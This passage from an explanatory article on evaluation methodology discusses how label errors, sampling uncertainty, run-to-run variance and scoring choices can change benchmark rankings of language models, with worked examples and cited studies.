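But the flip count is a worst case. It assumes that every labelling error gives A credit for a wrong answer when B's answer is correct, and that no error benefits B. Under the original labels, only A is right on 60 items and only B is right on 50. If errors were random, a 4 percent error rate would affect about two items in each group, and the effects would mostly cancel. To reverse the order, 6 of the 60 labels (10 percent) would have to be wrong, with B's answer correct each time. That is quite possible if A has learned the annotators' habits, but unlikely otherwise. A flip count below the likely number of errors is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the order is wrong.

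The most direct check is to re-annotate every item on which A and B give different answers. These are the 110 discordant items, plus any that both get wrong in different ways. If there are 40 of those, the total is 150. Changing labels on the other 850 items can't affect the gap. The review covers both systems' successes and failures, so it doesn't favour either one as long as the reviewers can't tell which system gave which answer. With three reviewers each spending two minutes per item, it takes 15 hours of reviewer time, compared with 100 for the whole benchmark. It doesn't give corrected scores for A and B, since both may share errors on the items nobody reviewed.

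### Bounds for other metrics

A similar bound exists for AUROC, which measures how well a confidence score separates two groups, such as right and wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) proves that e label errors among N items can shift AUROC by at most about 2e/N if the groups are equal in size. Each item is compared with every item in the other group, so one mislabelled item with the highest score spoils N/2 of the (N/2)² comparisons, a share of 2/N. Six errors in 1,000 items could therefore shift AUROC by up to about 0.012. Random errors are milder because they pull AUROC towards 0.5, the value for guessing.

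For rankings based on votes, it is harder to work out how many votes it would take to change the result, because each vote affects the estimated strength of many models at once. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. They approximated each vote's influence, dropped the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly. Dropping two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

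Huang and colleagues confirmed every reversal they report by recalculating the ranking, but their search can miss reversals, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile. The check takes under three minutes on a laptop. Rankings from MT-Bench were considerably more robust, which they think may be due to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. The votes are for older models, and dropping a vote is a weaker change than reversing it, so these counts probably understate how sensitive the rankings are to wrong votes.

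### Sampling uncertainty is a separate problem

The version table covers only uncertainty about the labels. Each row also has sampling uncertainty from the choice of test items.

The standard error of the gap between two models, measured in items, is roughly the square root of the number of discordant items, meaning items that only one of the two models gets right. A and B have 110 discordant items, so the standard error is about 10.5 and the 95 percent interval for A's 10-item lead runs from −11 to 31. That interval includes zero, so A's lead would not be significant even if every label were correct. B and C have 140 discordant items, 90 that only B gets right and 50 that only C gets right, and the interval for B's 40-item lead runs from 17 to 63.

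Every row of the version table should include the same calculation or a paired bootstrap. After the repair to the format rule, A's lead over B is 10, 3 or −2 items depending on the version, each with an interval of about 20 items either way. Averaging the three leads as if they came from separate experiments would be wrong, because they come from the same outputs on the same items. The interaction test that Kulshreshtha and colleagues used can check whether a version really changed the gap.

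Random variation between runs is a third source of uncertainty. *PolyRoute* (2026), a paper on a twelve-language benchmark, trained one system three times with different random seeds. The accuracies were 96.6, 96.9 and 95.7 percent, and any two versions gave different answers on 2.7 percent of the items. That 1.2-point range would equal 12 items in the invented benchmark, which is more than A's original lead.

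Either sampling error or variation between runs can be larger. Nitarach and colleagues report the two separately for each model. On one dataset, with examples in the prompt, variation between runs was about six times the sampling error for GPT-OSS-120B, but for Qwen3.5-27B the sampling error was about five times the variation between runs.

### The top group

When two systems are this close, it is better to identify every system that could be first than to pick one winner. A system belongs to this top group if, under at least one defensible version of the labels, it leads or can't be distinguished from the leader. In the example, the group is A and B. C is outside it under every version, so the conclusion that C doesn't belong is well supported.

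Resampling the items also shows whether a ranking survives sampling uncertainty. *PolyRoute* ranked 13 systems on 2,000 resamples. The top two had average ranks of 1.4 and 1.7, and six systems had overlapping ranks. Tests distinguished 55 of the 78 pairs of systems. The largest gap between two systems that the tests could not distinguish was 4.7 points, so small differences in the middle of that leaderboard mean little.

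Finding the best system usually takes fewer items than ranking all the systems. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, derives the ratio between the two numbers from bounds on the chance of an error. If the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ₁ and the closest pair anywhere in the ranking is Δmin apart, finding the leader takes (Δmin/Δ₁)² times as many items as ranking all the systems. With a lead of 4 points at the top and a smallest gap of 1 point further down, it takes one sixteenth as many. Both tasks take the same number of items when the top two systems are the closest pair, as A and B are.

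### RankJudge puts its hardest items back

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether their own filtering had shaped a ranking. The benchmark tests 21 language models as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which has a flaw that a model planted in a single turn. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The labels come from the instructions for planting the flaw, so a label is wrong if, for example, a second flaw was introduced by accident.

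The published version leaves out the hardest 5 percent of pairs, 34 in all, because a human audit found that bad labels were concentrated there. When Tang and colleagues put these pairs back and recalculated the ratings, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.997 with the published one, and the top ten judges kept their order.

The trimming therefore did not decide the result, but this was an easy test to pass. Few judges get the hardest pairs right, so those pairs can do little to distinguish between judges. The check also restores pairs without relabelling any. In the audit, 17 of 120 randomly chosen pairs had a wrong or ambiguous label. At that rate, about 80 of the 583 unaudited pairs would too, and the trimming can have removed at most 34 of those.

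A harder check of theirs did change the ranks of two judges. GPT-5.5 had written the original conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges hardly moved (Spearman 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A single correlation for the whole ranking would not have shown the two changes that matter most to anyone choosing between those models.

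### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every combination of defensible choices. In the example, the choices might be three annotation versions, two matching rules (full date, or day and month only) and two ways of handling ambiguous notices (keep or remove), which gives 12 combinations. Suppose A leads in seven, B leads in four, and they tie in one, while C is last in all 12. The conclusion that C is last is then solid, but whether A beats B depends on the choices.

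A's lead in seven of the 12 combinations does not mean that A has a 58 percent probability of being better, because the combinations share most of their labels and are not a random sample. Adding two more versions that resemble the original would raise A's count without adding any evidence.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) does something similar for models that turn text into numerical representations. It recalculates each model's rank under many combinations of datasets and ranking methods, and recommends a model most strongly if its rank is stable under both. Where only one dataset exists, it marks the recommendation as conditional. The datasets' labels stay fixed, so the method doesn't test whether rankings survive a change of labels.

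A follow-up, *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026), warns that a ranking may look stable merely because the datasets are few or redundant. The same can happen with annotation versions that differ in only a few labels.

### When the versions disagree

The log narrows a disagreement down to particular items, and someone can then read them. The right response depends on what they find:

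- If one version is plainly wrong, as with the two notices about past events, fix it and re-score.
- If the versions follow different conventions, such as whether a national football team is a location or an organisation, choose the convention that suits the intended use and give the other result as well.
- If an item has two reasonable answers, accept both, or report how the conclusion changes with each.

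In the example, we can then conclude from the data that A and B both beat C, but not which of the two is better.

Researchers have to name the main version of the labels, the matching rule and the treatment of ambiguous items before they see the scores. Otherwise, someone promoting A could report a lead of 10 on the original gold labels while someone promoting B reported a lead of 4 on the script's first output, and both would be quoting real results. If a flaw turns up later, as it did with the format rule, the paper should give the result before and after the repair. SimpleTOD's developers set a good example by basing their claim on the uncleaned labels.

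### Reporting practice and the cybersecurity audit

Two papers can use the same gold labels and still get different rankings if they score outputs differently. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten language models. On one benchmark, the same stored outputs from one model scored 0.3 percent when the scorer required an exact match and 80.0 percent when it required only the beginning to match. On another, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scored 100 percent if unreadable answers were excluded and 0.2 percent if they counted as wrong.

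They then reran every benchmark with uniform prompts, settings and scoring, leaving the questions and gold answers unchanged. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Resampling the questions 5,000 times almost never changed the direction of these larger moves, so the choice of questions doesn't explain them.

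These rank changes came from both new outputs and new scoring. The uniform setup also involves debatable choices, such as using a language model to decide whether an answer matches. Still, the audit strongly supports fixing the scorer before comparing annotation versions, since a faulty scorer can have a much larger effect than any of the label corrections.

Documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of 72 settings across the eight benchmarks. Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing the scoring program, the exact prompts, where the labels came from, how unreadable answers were treated and how stable the ranks are. They also recommend keeping raw outputs so that others can re-score them later. *Hard or Mislabeled?* asks model developers to report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues would add their reference-sensitivity band.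 For a comparison of systems, the most useful additions are the exact annotation version, the version table and the items on which the versions disagree.

### Costs and blind spots

Most of these checks take little work once the model outputs are saved. Human reading takes the most time. Each check also misses some problems.

| Check | Cost in the example | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Version table | three re-scorings, if the versions exist | errors common to all versions |
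| Removing one rule at a time | three more re-scorings | errors that no rule touches |
| Reading changed and unchanged labels | 135 labels | rare errors, and mistakes the reviewers share |
| Flip count | one subtraction | whether the errors favour either system |
| Re-annotating items where A and B differ | 150 items | errors on items where both gave the same answer |
| Bootstrap or McNemar's test | seconds of computing | any error in the labels |
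| Multiverse analysis | 12 re-scorings | choices that nobody thought to vary |

Errors shared by every version of the labels are the hardest to detect. Suppose some notices print the date as 04/05/2026, and the annotators, the script and the expert all record it as 4 May, but the organisers were American and meant 5 April. The versions would agree, the conclusion would pass every check above, and a system that correctly answered 5 April would be marked wrong each time. Only information from outside the labelling process, such as the organisers' own calendars, would expose the mistake.

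This can happen with expert labels too. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analysed ratings of classroom teaching by experts and by two families of models. One family seemed to do better than people by standard metrics, but methods that allowed for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in the ratings of both models and people. Re-scoring the models against more ratings from similar experts could easily have missed these problems, because the new ratings might have had the same biases.
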